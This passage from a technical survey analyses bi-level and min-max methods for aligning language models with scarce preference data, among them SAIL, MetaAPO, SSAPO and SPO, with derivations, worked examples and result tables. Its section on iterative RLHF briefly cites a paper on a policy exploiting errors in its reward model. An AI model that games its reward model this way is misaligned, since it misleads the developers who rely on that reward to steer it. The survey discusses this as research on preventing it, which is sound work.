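It contains the inverse of the lower-level Hessian, which nobody can form for a model with billions of parameters.

Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, approximates the trained policy with a fixed number of policy-gradient steps and then updates the reward once. They prove that it converges at a rate of order $1/T$, assuming among other things that the optimal policy is unique. They tested it on simulated robots, not language models, and it needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task.

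### SAIL turns the two levels into one

The closed form for the optimal policy removes the Hessian. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, write the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels within each pair. Substituting this into the upper level leaves a single problem over the policy's parameters:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[F_\theta\big],$$

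where $F_\theta$ is DPO's loss on a labelled pair with its sign reversed. The only change from DPO is that the pairs come from the policy in training. The gradient is DPO's usual gradient plus

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\,F_\theta\big].$$

Both parts need only first derivatives of log-probabilities, so the extra term can be added to an existing DPO program. In their version of this formula, Ding and colleagues mistakenly print the gradient for the preferred response twice. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) derive the correct version in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*.

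According to Ding and colleagues, the extra term pushes the policy to write pairs that are as diverse as possible, which helps exploration. A two-response example, not from their paper, shows a drawback. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability and $\beta=1$. A pair of identical responses always has a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.69$, while a pair with both A and B has a lower average loss if the policy predicts the labels better than chance. The extra term therefore favours mixed pairs, which are most common when the policy writes A and B equally often.

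If 70% of people prefer A, repeatedly sampling and refitting without the extra term ends with a policy that writes A 70% of the time, while using the full gradient ends with one that writes A 67% of the time. If everyone prefers A, the figures are 100% and 77%. Ding and colleagues multiply the extra term by a coefficient, and values of 0.2 to 0.3 gave their best results. A coefficient of 0.3 gives 69% in the first case and 87% in the second.

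The result weakens the argument that ignoring the dependence always misaligns the policy. If one reward explains all the labels and the model can represent it, that reward is the best fit whichever pairs the policy generates, as long as they cover every comparison, so refitting on fresh pairs needs no correction. The extra term steers the policy towards comparisons that are easy to predict, which are not necessarily those with responses people like. PARL's general form also allows an upper-level score that rates the policy's behaviour directly, in which case the extra term would favour behaviour with high ratings.

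### Labels from the policy itself

SAIL still needs someone to label the new pairs. To avoid this, Ding and colleagues let the policy supply some of the labels. Its log-ratios imply a reward, so they also imply a probability $p_\theta$ that one response beats another. The labels come from the mixture

$$q_\theta=\lambda\,p_\theta+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{off}},$$

where $p_{\text{off}}$ is the preference probability estimated from the original dataset. Because $q_\theta$ depends on the policy, the gradient gains another term, $\lambda$ times the average of $F_\theta\nabla_\theta F_\theta$ over labels drawn from $p_\theta$.

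If the policy supplied every label, the objective for a pair would be $p_\theta\log p_\theta+(1-p_\theta)\log(1-p_\theta)$. This is the negative entropy of the policy's own preference and doesn't depend on human preferences, so maximising it makes the policy more certain of whatever it already prefers.

With a mixture, the human labels limit this effect but do not remove it. For example, if 60% of the original labels for a pair favour A and $\lambda=0.3$, then, ignoring the sampling term, training settles where the policy predicts that A wins 67% of the time. If the few available labels favoured the worse response 60 to 40, the policy would exaggerate that mistake by the same amount. When $\lambda$ exceeds one half, a policy near an even split drifts away from it even if the human labels are evenly split.

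Ding and colleagues compared three versions of SAIL with ordinary DPO. The first keeps the dataset's responses and adds the policy's labels, the second also samples new responses, and the third labels those new responses with a separate reward model. They first trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, then used the best settings to train a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on UltraFeedback. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's preferred one.

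| Method | Win-rate gain over DPO, Qwen (points) | Extra training time, Qwen | Win rate, Phi-3 (%) | Win rate, Llama 3 (%) | MT-Bench, Phi-3 | MT-Bench, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 34.2 | 39.1 | 8.44 | 8.05 |
| Dataset responses, own labels | 3.9 | 12% | 40.9 | 36.4 | 8.15 | 8.08 |
| New responses, own labels | 11.6 | 86% | 46.7 | 50.4 | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| New responses, reward-model labels | 11.4 | 189% | 42.3 | 47.2 | 8.37 | 8.61 |

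The version with dataset responses behaves as the entropy argument predicts. On Llama 3, it raised the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses from 3.32 to 4.30, but its win rate was lower than DPO's. Ding and colleagues suspect that this version overfits to the kind of responses in the dataset.

New responses helped much more, and the policy's own labels did about as well as those of a seven-billion-parameter reward model. The policy's labels contain no new information about people, so the gain must come from something else. The added terms may push the policy further in the direction already set by the original pairs. If so, DPO with more training or a smaller $\beta$ might gain as much. Ding and colleagues did not use iterative DPO or PPO as main baselines because of the computation they require. Iterative DPO also trains on new responses but lacks the added terms,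 so without that comparison the results do not separate the effect of those terms from the effect of new responses.

### Allowing for unreliable labels

An online method can amplify errors in its labels, because the policy moves towards the responses that the labels wrongly favour and then samples more of them. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal therefore optimise SAIL's objective for the worst-case labels, assuming that each pair's true preference probability differs from the observed one by at most a set amount $\rho$.

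This worst case has an exact formula. Let $h_\theta$ be the gap between two responses in $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The loss when the label favours one response differs from the loss when it favours the other by exactly $\beta|h_\theta|$. Shifting the label probability by $\rho$ can thus raise the expected loss by at most $\rho\beta|h_\theta|$, and the robust loss is

$$L_\rho(\theta)=L_{\text{SAIL}}(\theta)+\rho\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[|h_\theta|\big].$$

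For a single pair with fixed sampling, the penalty makes the policy shift every preference toward 50% by up to $\rho$. With $\rho=0.1$, it treats an 80% preference as 70% and ignores any preference between 40% and 60%. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal also prove that stochastic gradient updates approach a stationary point of this loss. Setting $\rho=0$ gives a guarantee for ordinary SAIL, though only for simple policies that choose from a finite list of responses.

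The experiment uses such a policy, with seven parameters and 12 candidate responses per prompt. The training labels are biased towards a style feature whenever it conflicts with the true reward. The table gives results averaged over ten runs, with this bias shifting the preference probability by up to 0.075.

| Method | Loss with true preferences | Loss with worst-case labels | Average size of $h_\theta$ |
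|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.493 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.003 |
| SAIL with an extra KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.6931 is $\log 2$, the loss of the untrained reference policy. The robust policy is barely affected by bad labels because it learns almost nothing from any labels. Ordinary SAIL improved on the reference loss by only 0.0008, so the experiment had little preference signal for a robust method to protect. An ordinary KL penalty with a tuned strength did about as well as the robust one.

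Choosing the radius $\rho$ is also difficult. Validation selected a radius equal to the true size of the bias, but the validation score used that size, which a developer would not know. When Li, Gaur and Aggarwal instead allowed the true reward to fall by at most 0.001, the best radius was a fortieth of the bias.

### Choosing where to generate new pairs

Generating and labelling new responses for every prompt is slow, and many of the original pairs may still be useful. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta-Weighted Adaptive Preference Optimization, or MetaAPO, which learns where new pairs are worth generating. A small neural network with one hidden layer takes the log-probability that the current policy assigns to an original pair's label and outputs a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.

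With probability $1-w$, where $w$ is the pair's weight, the policy writes eight new responses to the prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst as a new pair. Training then uses $w$ times the loss on the original pair plus $1-w$ times the loss on the new one. Pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled tend to get high weights, so the method rarely generates new responses for them.

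Every eight training steps, the method freezes the policy and updates the network so that $w$ falls when the policy gives the new pair's label a higher log-probability than the original's. For example, $w$ falls for pairs where the policy gives the original label a probability of 0.4 and the new label 0.7. The update uses no trusted set. The network minimises the same weighted loss as the policy, so it gives more weight to the pair whose label the policy gives the higher probability, even if that label is worse.

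Yang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They trained the reward model on the same pairs, so the online methods had no preference data that DPO lacked. The last three rows of the table show MetaAPO with one part changed.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.15 | 28.9 | 6.94 |
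| Online DPO | 43.75 | 38.0 | 7.33 |
| PPO | 45.33 | 40.8 | 7.35 |
| MetaAPO | 47.48 | 43.9 | 7.56 |
| MetaAPO, equal loss weights | 39.25 | 39.2 | 7.15 |
| MetaAPO, fixed weighting rule | 43.07 | 38.3 | 7.06 |
| MetaAPO, new pairs for every prompt | 46.13 | 40.2 | 6.96 |

The large gain comes from moving from DPO to the online methods. Not all of it is due to fresh data, since SimPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss, reached 37.31% on AlpacaEval 2 with the fixed pairs alone. MetaAPO leads PPO by about two to three points on the two win rates. The comparison with a fixed rule suggests that learning the weights matters, though Yang and colleagues don't report the spread across runs.

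On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, MetaAPO's lead over PPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrank to 0.6 points, and plain DPO had the best MT-Bench score. MetaAPO's clearest advantage is efficiency. It generated and labelled 42% fewer online samples than standard online methods and took about half as long as online DPO. A reward model did the labelling, so the 42% reduction does not measure a saving in human work.

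### Keeping the question and replacing the answer

A weight on a training example applies to the question and the answer together. If a good question comes with a harmful answer, lowering the weight removes both, and the model never learns a good answer to that question. *A Unified Understanding of Offline Data Selection and Online Self-refining Generation* (Xiao and Chen, 2025) addresses this problem for supervised fine-tuning and leaves preference data to future work.

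They start by learning a weight for each question-answer pair from a small validation set, as in the previous section. Assuming the model can fit either the training set or the validation set perfectly, but not both at once, they prove that training with the learned weights beats training on any mixture of the two sets that includes some of the training set. Under the same assumptions, training on the validation set alone would also reach zero validation loss.

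The fixed weights have another weakness, since they cannot follow changes in the model. Xiao and Chen therefore hide the original answers to a fraction of the questions, say 10%, and let the current model write new ones. The upper level continues to learn a weight for each question. The model rewrites its answers only at intervals, and between rewrites the algorithm multiplies the gradient for each answer by an importance ratio,

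$$\rho_y=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

which corrects for the answer having come from an older version of the model. If the old model gave an answer a probability of 0.02 and the current model gives it 0.03, the answer counts 1.5 times.

Xiao and Chen interpret this ratio as a data weight. They show that a related bi-level problem, which treats each answer's loss as a separate objective, implicitly weights the answers to a question in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The full weight of an answer is then its question's learned weight times its importance ratio. This is only approximate, because the argument treats $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as a constant although it differs between answers. If a second answer's probability fell from 0.04 to 0.02, its ratio would be 0.5. The first answer's ratio would be three times as large, but its implicit weight would be only 1.5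 times as large. Ratios can also become very large or very small for long answers. If the log-probability of each token rises by 0.01, a 300-token answer gets a ratio of about 20.

A further limit of training on a model's own answers is that the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ averages to zero over fresh samples from the model, because the probabilities sum to one. The average stays zero with the importance ratio included. New answers therefore push the model in no particular direction on average, until it has trained on the same samples long enough to start memorising them. Much of the benefit may come from removing poor original answers. Deleting the same questions without generating new answers would show how much the new answers add.

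The experiments fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on two tasks. One used the Alpaca-cleaned instruction set for training and high-quality OpenOrca examples for validation. The other used RedOrca for training, which includes 22,000 potentially unsafe examples, and BlueOrca for validation, which contains only safe ones. The table gives losses averaged over four runs.

| Method | OpenOrca loss | Hours, OpenOrca task | BlueOrca loss | RedOrca loss |
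|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set only | 0.92 | 10.5 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| Equal mixture with validation set | 0.84 | – | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| Learned weights, original answers | 0.80 | 11.8 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| New answers for 5% of questions | 0.80 | 13.3 | 0.84 | 1.22 |
| New answers for 10% | 0.78 | 13.8 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Several new answers for 10% | 0.76 | 30.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| New answers for the lowest-weighted 10% | – | – | 0.82 | 1.02 |

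The experiments used five new answers per question for OpenOrca and two for BlueOrca. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model showed the same pattern on OpenOrca, where the loss fell from 1.41 with an equal mixture to 1.38 with learned weights and 1.32 with five new answers per question. Replacing 20% of the answers gave a higher training-set loss than replacing 5% or 10%, which Xiao and Chen attribute to noisy answers early in training.

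New answers lowered the validation loss only slightly compared with learned weights on the original answers, by 0 to 0.04 on OpenOrca and by 0.01 to 0.03 on BlueOrca. The last row suggests that rewriting the lowest-weighted answers works better than rewriting a fixed random selection. But that row's large gain is on RedOrca, and a lower loss on data that includes unsafe answers does not by itself mean that the model is safer.

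### Can generated labels make up for scarce ones?

A reward model trained on a fixed set of human judgements can label new responses, so the same judgements provide more training data. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the online methods used a reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO and did far better than DPO. Generated labels can therefore make preference data less stale, provided that the reward model still ranks responses well as the policy changes.

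Pairs labelled by the reward model cannot correct its errors. In the example with three responses, suppose people like C no better than A or B. With 39 comparisons, there is about a 10% chance that C wins at least 60% of them and looks clearly better. A reward model fitted to those comparisons would score C higher in every new pair containing it, however many there were. Spending half of the 1,000 human labels on pairs from the trained policy gives 270 comparisons involving C, and the chance of the same mistake falls below one in a thousand.

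Unlike the model's own labels, labels from a model trained elsewhere bring in other people's judgements. SAIL's version with a separate reward model uses such labels, as does any method that uses a commercial model to compare responses. Scarcity then matters less because there is more preference data, not because of the nested formulation. The labels also carry over the outside model's biases. For instance, GPT-4 labelled MetaAPO's training pairs and GPT-4o scored its results, so the evaluation would not reveal any bias the two models share.

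The experiments in this area also give little evidence about scarcity. The SAIL and MetaAPO experiments on language models used 10,000 pairs or more, and their main comparisons did not vary the number of original labels. A direct test would cut the original labels to a few hundred, then compare generated labels with the same number of fresh human labels on the current policy's responses.

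## Two-level, worst-case and single-level problems told apart

The methods described so far all write alignment as a two-level problem, but some of them reduce to a single level. If a nested problem has the same solution as a single loss on the same data, ordinary training on that loss would help just as much when preference pairs are few.

### A test by substitution

A method is bi-level in substance if its upper-level loss depends on the lower-level solution and substituting that solution into the loss does not remove the dependence. If there is no such dependence to begin with, the two problems can be solved one after the other. If the lower-level solution has a formula, substituting it may leave an ordinary loss in one set of variables.

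In a min-max problem, both levels optimise the same expression in opposite directions, so the upper level depends only on the lower level's best value. The two-source example from the first section shows why this is easier than a general bi-level problem. Sources with means 1 and 5 give the fit $y^*=5-4w$, and the lowest lower-level loss is $16w(1-w)$. Suppose an adversary chooses $w$ to maximise that loss. Its derivative is $16-32w$. Differentiating the loss with respect to $w$ while holding $y^*$ fixed gives $(y^*-1)^2-(y^*-5)^2$. At $w=0.25$, $y^*$ is 4 and both derivatives equal 8. By the envelope theorem, the shift in $y^*$ has no first-order effect because $y^*$ already minimises the loss.

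With a trusted mean of 2, the upper-level loss is $(y^*-2)^2$. This loss depends on $w$ only through $y^*$, so the derivative with $y^*$ held fixed is now zero and the whole hypergradient comes from the change in $y^*$. The solution also differs, with $w=0.75$ here and $w=0.5$ in the worst-case problem. Weighting a large dataset by a small trusted one is therefore truly bi-level, because the trusted loss differs from the training loss and no formula gives the parameters of a trained network.

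### What AIHF reduces to

In AIHF, the policy enters the upper level only through the demonstration loss. Setting $w_1=0$ removes that loss and leaves ordinary reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning. With $w_1>0$ the upper level does depend on the policy, but one can write the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does. What remains is a single loss on the policy:

$$\min_\pi\; -w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

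Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $P$ the set of preference pairs. This is the loss of Direct AIHF, which Li and colleagues obtain by relaxing the requirement that the policy be optimal for a reward the reward model can represent. If the reward can take any value, the two problems are equivalent. In the earlier example, where the demonstrations are evenly split and the pairs favour A 70 to 30, this loss also gives a policy that writes A 60% of the time.

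Reducing the problem to a single loss therefore keeps the benefit of pooling, since that loss uses the same demonstrations and pairs. Nesting can add a separate reward network, which may generalise differently from the policy, and reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses. In the experiments described earlier, these additions mattered for the one-billion-parameter models but hardly at all for the seven-billion-parameter ones.

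Substitution can also reduce the problem to a single level whose data still depend on the policy, as in SAIL. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends that reduction from pairs of responses to rankings of several.

### Reward-learning fine-tuning as a min-max problem

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* drops the preference pairs and keeps only the demonstration term. Under the closed form, the upper level then maximises the average of $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\tfrac1\beta r(x,y;\theta)-\log Z_\theta(x)$ over the demonstrations. The derivation of the closed form also showed that the best value of the lower-level objective is $\beta\log Z_\theta(x)$. Dividing by $\beta$ and reversing the sign gives

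$$-\log Z_\theta(x)=\min_\pi\Big\{-\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi}[r(x,\tilde y;\theta)]+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Inserting this and dropping $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which does not depend on $\theta$, turns the bi-level problem into

$$\max_\theta\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D,\;\tilde y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(x,y;\theta)-r(x,\tilde y;\theta)}{\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

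The envelope theorem now applies, so the gradient with respect to the reward can be computed with the policy held fixed. This is why the lower-level Hessian cancelled in AIHF. Full AIHF is also a min-max problem, because its preference loss does not involve the policy.

One stated advantage over supervised fine-tuning is that the method copies the data less literally. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is the third response. Fine-tuning gives that response probability 1. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, the min-max solution gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 79% when $R/\beta=2$, and gives each of the others 11%. (The paper's table prints twice the correct figure for the other two responses, so its probabilities sum to more than 1.) Copying less literally is useful when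 data are scarce, but this effect comes from the bound on the reward. One could impose the same limit on the policy directly, by not letting $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ vary by more than $R/\beta$ across responses.

The paper's implicit version trains the policy without a separate reward model. Its gradient is the average gradient of $\log\pi$ on demonstrations minus the average on the policy's own samples. With fresh samples, the subtracted term is zero on average, so the gradient is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The implemented method differs because it refreshes its samples only at intervals and applies a log-sigmoid to the gap between each demonstration and sample. If it samples only once, it is the same as SPIN. On the six benchmarks used for AIHF, a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model averaged 59.48%, SPIN reached 61.02% after two rounds, and four settings with more frequent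 sampling scored between 59.85% and 61.03%.

The experiment with a separate reward model used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. It trained the reward once on 10,000 demonstrations and then the policy once, without alternating between the two levels. The policy still beat fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, which suggests that a learned reward can help without nesting. The margin is hard to interpret because the Beaver reward model both picked the demonstrations and scored the results.

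### Training against the worst preference distribution

A Stackelberg game has a leader who moves first and a follower who responds. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, make the policy the leader. The follower picks the least favourable distribution of reward gaps close to the gaps that the policy implies on the recorded pairs. Closeness means the 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average shift that turns one distribution into the other. Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO) solves

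$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\alpha:\;W_1(\alpha,\hat\alpha_\pi)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\alpha}\big[\log\sigma(\xi)\big],$$

where $\hat\alpha_\pi$ is the distribution of recorded gaps and $\epsilon$ the allowed shift.

Chu and colleagues prove that SGPO's regret, its shortfall from the best policy for a given distribution, is at most $2\epsilon$ for every distribution within $\epsilon$. They also state that DPO's regret is at least $\delta-2\epsilon$ when the target distribution lies at distance $\delta$ from the gaps of the DPO policy. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, SGPO's regret is at most 0.02 and DPO's is at least 0.08, which looks like a fourfold advantage for SGPO.

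However, this comparison of SGPO's and DPO's regret bounds does not hold. SGPO's bound covers only distributions within $\epsilon$, while DPO's bound is positive only beyond $2\epsilon$. The score inside the regret also depends only on $\alpha$, not on the policy, so the regret as defined is zero for every policy, including DPO's.

A lemma in the same paper removes the follower. The slope of $-\log\sigma$ is never steeper than 1, so an average shift of $\epsilon$ can raise the average loss by at most $\epsilon$. The follower can get arbitrarily close to that limit by lowering a tiny share of the gaps by a very large amount. The worst case is therefore DPO's average log-likelihood minus $\epsilon$, and since $\epsilon$ does not depend on the policy, SGPO and DPO have the same solution.

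Chu and colleagues consider this case too restrictive for practice. Their algorithm, SSAPO, confines the gaps to a window so that the follower cannot move a few of them very far. It approximates the loss with a piecewise linear function, then uses a linear program to find the worst-case distribution. With the window, the follower's effect can vary with the policy, so the problem is a true min-max problem.

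SSAPO starts with DPO on 2,000 labelled UltraFeedback pairs, about 3.3% of the dataset. It then runs three rounds on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 further prompts. In each round, the policy ranks its own responses and trains on the resulting pairs with the worst-case weights. SPA also labels its own responses but has no worst-case step. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, including a length-controlled rate that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

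| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO on 2,000 pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
| Mistral 7B, SPA | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |
| Mistral 7B, SSAPO | 24.44 | 35.82 | 6.68 |
| Zephyr 7B, all labels | 11.75 | 10.03 | 6.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO on 2,000 pairs | 20.61 | 18.04 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, SPA | 21.85 | 24.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, SSAPO | 33.33 | 40.12 | 8.03 |

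SSAPO beat a model trained on thirty times as many labels, but the worst-case step accounts for the smaller part of its gain. With $\epsilon=0$, which leaves self-labelling and plain DPO, Mistral already reached 19.76%. Self-labelling supplied about 11 of the 15 points gained over DPO, and the worst-case step supplied the rest. SSAPO's raw win rate is also far above its length-controlled rate, which suggests that its answers grew longer, and its MT-Bench score on Mistral is slightly below DPO's.

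The remaining five points are not much larger than the variation between runs. In a separate test of label noise, the Mistral run without noise scored 26.90% instead of 24.44%. Flipping a quarter of the 2,000 labels lowered Mistral's score to 19.70% but raised Llama's from 33.33% to 43.74%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the noise prevented overfitting, but large differences between runs would explain the result equally well.

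Worst-case games can also help choose which comparisons to label when the labelling budget is small. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train one policy to maximise the disagreement within an ensemble of preference models and an opposing policy to minimise it. The trained policies produced more comparisons than reference policies did in which the disagreement passed a threshold and the evaluator reversed the preference of an oracle, which stood in for the true judgement. Such comparisons are candidates for new human labels. DPO's loss on existing pairs does not address this choice of data.

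A Stackelberg game reduces to a worst-case problem only if leader and follower have opposite objectives. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats the policy as the leader and the reward model, which developers retrain on the policy's responses, as the follower. The reward model fits labels and does not oppose the policy, so the problem remains two-level. The policy's effective reward is the current score plus a term for how its responses will change the reward model's later weights. According to the paper, ignoring that term causes alignment collapse, and restoring it discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. The policy's influence on the reward model should be larger when there are few other labels to constrain it.

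### A preference loss above a supervised loss

Minimising DPO's loss widens the gap between two responses, but it need not make the preferred one more likely. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out when it fails to. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. To first order, one DPO step changes these log-probabilities in proportion to

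$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

If $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change by $-1$ and $-3$. Both responses become less likely, but the loss still falls because the gap between them grows by 2. Jian and colleagues state that the preferred response always gains probability relative to the rejected one, which holds for log-probabilities but not for probabilities. In this example, if the preferred response starts at 50% and the rejected one at 1%, the preferred one loses far more probability.

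When a rejected response loses probability, other responses gain it. Jian and colleagues argue that much of it can go to whichever response was most likely at the start, even if nobody preferred it. Suppose the preferred response has a probability of 10%, the rejected one 30% and an unlabelled one 60%. Raising the preferred response's log-score by 0.1 and lowering the rejected one's by 0.1 changes the probabilities to 11.3%, 27.6% and 61.1%, so the unlabelled response gains almost as much as the preferred one.

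To check this on a real model, they sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12" from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used five correct answers as preferred and five wrong ones as rejected, and left the model's most likely answer out of both sets. DPO made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but also raised the probability of the left-out answer. The test covers only one prompt. If the left-out answer was wrong, adding it to the rejected set would have been a simpler remedy.

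At the upper level, Stable Preference Optimization (SPO) minimises DPO's loss over adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the network. The lower level fits the main weights by supervised fine-tuning. DPO's loss depends on the main weights, which have no closed-form solution, so SPO is bi-level as written. SPO also adds a penalty when the rejected response has a larger gradient than the preferred one.

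The solver brings SPO close to a single loss. With $\theta$ for the adapters and $\phi$ for the main weights, it minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\Big(L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,\phi)-\min_{\phi'}L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,\phi')\Big)$$

plus the gradient penalty. Without the subtracted minimum, this is Direct AIHF's combination of a preference loss and a supervised loss. The minimum affects only the adapters' gradient. By the envelope theorem, it cancels the supervised part of that gradient when the main weights are near their optimum. In effect, the supervised loss trains the main weights, and DPO's loss trains both the main weights and the adapters.

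The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters (%) | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.3 | 5.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then SPO | 49.3 | 54.4 |

SPO scored four to five points higher than fine-tuning alone, while DPO scored lower. The obvious single-level control is DPO with an added supervised loss. Jian and colleagues tried this but put the results in an appendix, so the main comparison shows that a supervised objective helps, but not that it has to be at the lower level. The supervised objective should matter more when preference pairs are few, because the pairs constrain fewer of the model's responses, but the main experiments do not vary the number of pairs to test this.

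### Reward models for domains without preference data

Nesting can also help transfer preferences from domains with preference data to one without. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) trains one reward model across several domains, with a separate lower-level policy for each. The lower level is supervised fine-tuning on a domain's demonstrations, with each demonstration weighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a demonstration whose reward is one unit higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. The upper level adjusts the reward model so that the resulting policy gives preferred responses in that domain a higher probability than rejected ones. For a new domain, the developer keeps the reward model fixed and runs only the weighted fine-tuning, which needs demonstrations but no preference pairs.

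Substitution nearly removes the lower level here too. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the distribution of the domain's demonstrations, the ideal policy is proportional to $p(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The upper-level loss would then compare

$$\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

with zero, which is a Bradley–Terry loss with a correction for how common each response is. But nobody knows $p$, and a policy trained briefly on samples is not the ideal one. Jia therefore runs between 50 and 200 fine-tuning steps from a fine-tuned starting point and differentiates through all of them. The reward thus learns to be useful to a policy with that much training.

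The experiments used an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model and tested it on 22 domains held out from training. Four were categories of Amazon reviews, where the model had to continue a review with positive sentiment. Jia trained on three categories, with preference pairs written by GPT-4, and tested on the fourth, holding out each category in turn. The other 18 were subject areas in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of Reddit questions and answers. Jia divided them into six groups of three and held out one group at a time, training on the other 15 areas. The policies ranked held-out pairs correctly 86% of the time for the reviews and 75% for the Reddit data.

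GPT-4 also compared each model's answers to the questions with the answers that people had preferred. The table averages the win rates over the 18 areas.

| Method | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55 |
| Upper-level preference loss alone, without nesting | 54 |
| DPO on pairs from the training areas | 57 |
| PPO, policy trained on the training areas | 57 |
| PPO, policy trained on the new area | 60 |
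| Nested method | 67 |

The nested method had the highest win rate in all 18 areas. The most informative baseline is PPO with the policy trained on the new area, because it also combines a reward model from the training areas with supervised data from the new one. The nested method beat it by about seven points. Some of that lead could come from the policy training, since PPO samples its own responses while the nested method reweights existing ones. Fitting an ordinary reward model to all 15 areas and using it for the same weighted fine-tuning would separate the effect of the nested reward training from that of the policy training.

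This is the closest any of these methods comes to using nesting for something that a single loss on the same pairs does not obviously match. It relies on preference pairs from many other domains, so it does not reduce the total amount of feedback needed. Jia did not test how performance changes with fewer of those pairs.

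## Computing the gradient through a trained model

Using a small trusted dataset to weight a large one does not reduce to a single-level problem, so the upper level needs a hypergradient. AIHF uses a closed-form hypergradient, and the one-step methods account for only a single training step. Three general techniques are designed to account for the whole training run.

### The exact hypergradient

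Take the general problem, with upper-level variable $x$, lower-level loss $g(x,y)$ and upper-level loss $f(x,y)$. At the trained model the gradient of the lower-level loss is zero, whatever $x$ is:

$$\nabla_y g(x, y^*(x)) = 0.$$

Both arguments change with $x$, so differentiating this equation gives two terms,

$$\nabla^2_{yx} g + H\,\frac{dy^*}{dx} = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{yy} g.$$

Suppose $H$ has an inverse, as it does when the lower-level loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The implicit function theorem then gives $dy^*/dx = -H^{-1}\nabla^2_{yx} g$, and the chain rule gives the hypergradient

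$$\nabla F(x) = \nabla_x f - \nabla^2_{xy} g\; H^{-1}\, \nabla_y f.$$

From right to left, $\nabla_y f$ is the gradient of the trusted loss with respect to the model's parameters, $H^{-1}$ relates a small change in the training loss's gradient to the resulting change in the trained parameters, and $\nabla^2_{xy} g$ measures how much each upper-level variable changes that training gradient. When $x$ holds data weights, row $i$ of $\nabla^2_{xy} g$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, and the formula becomes the one Ivanova and Ablin use.

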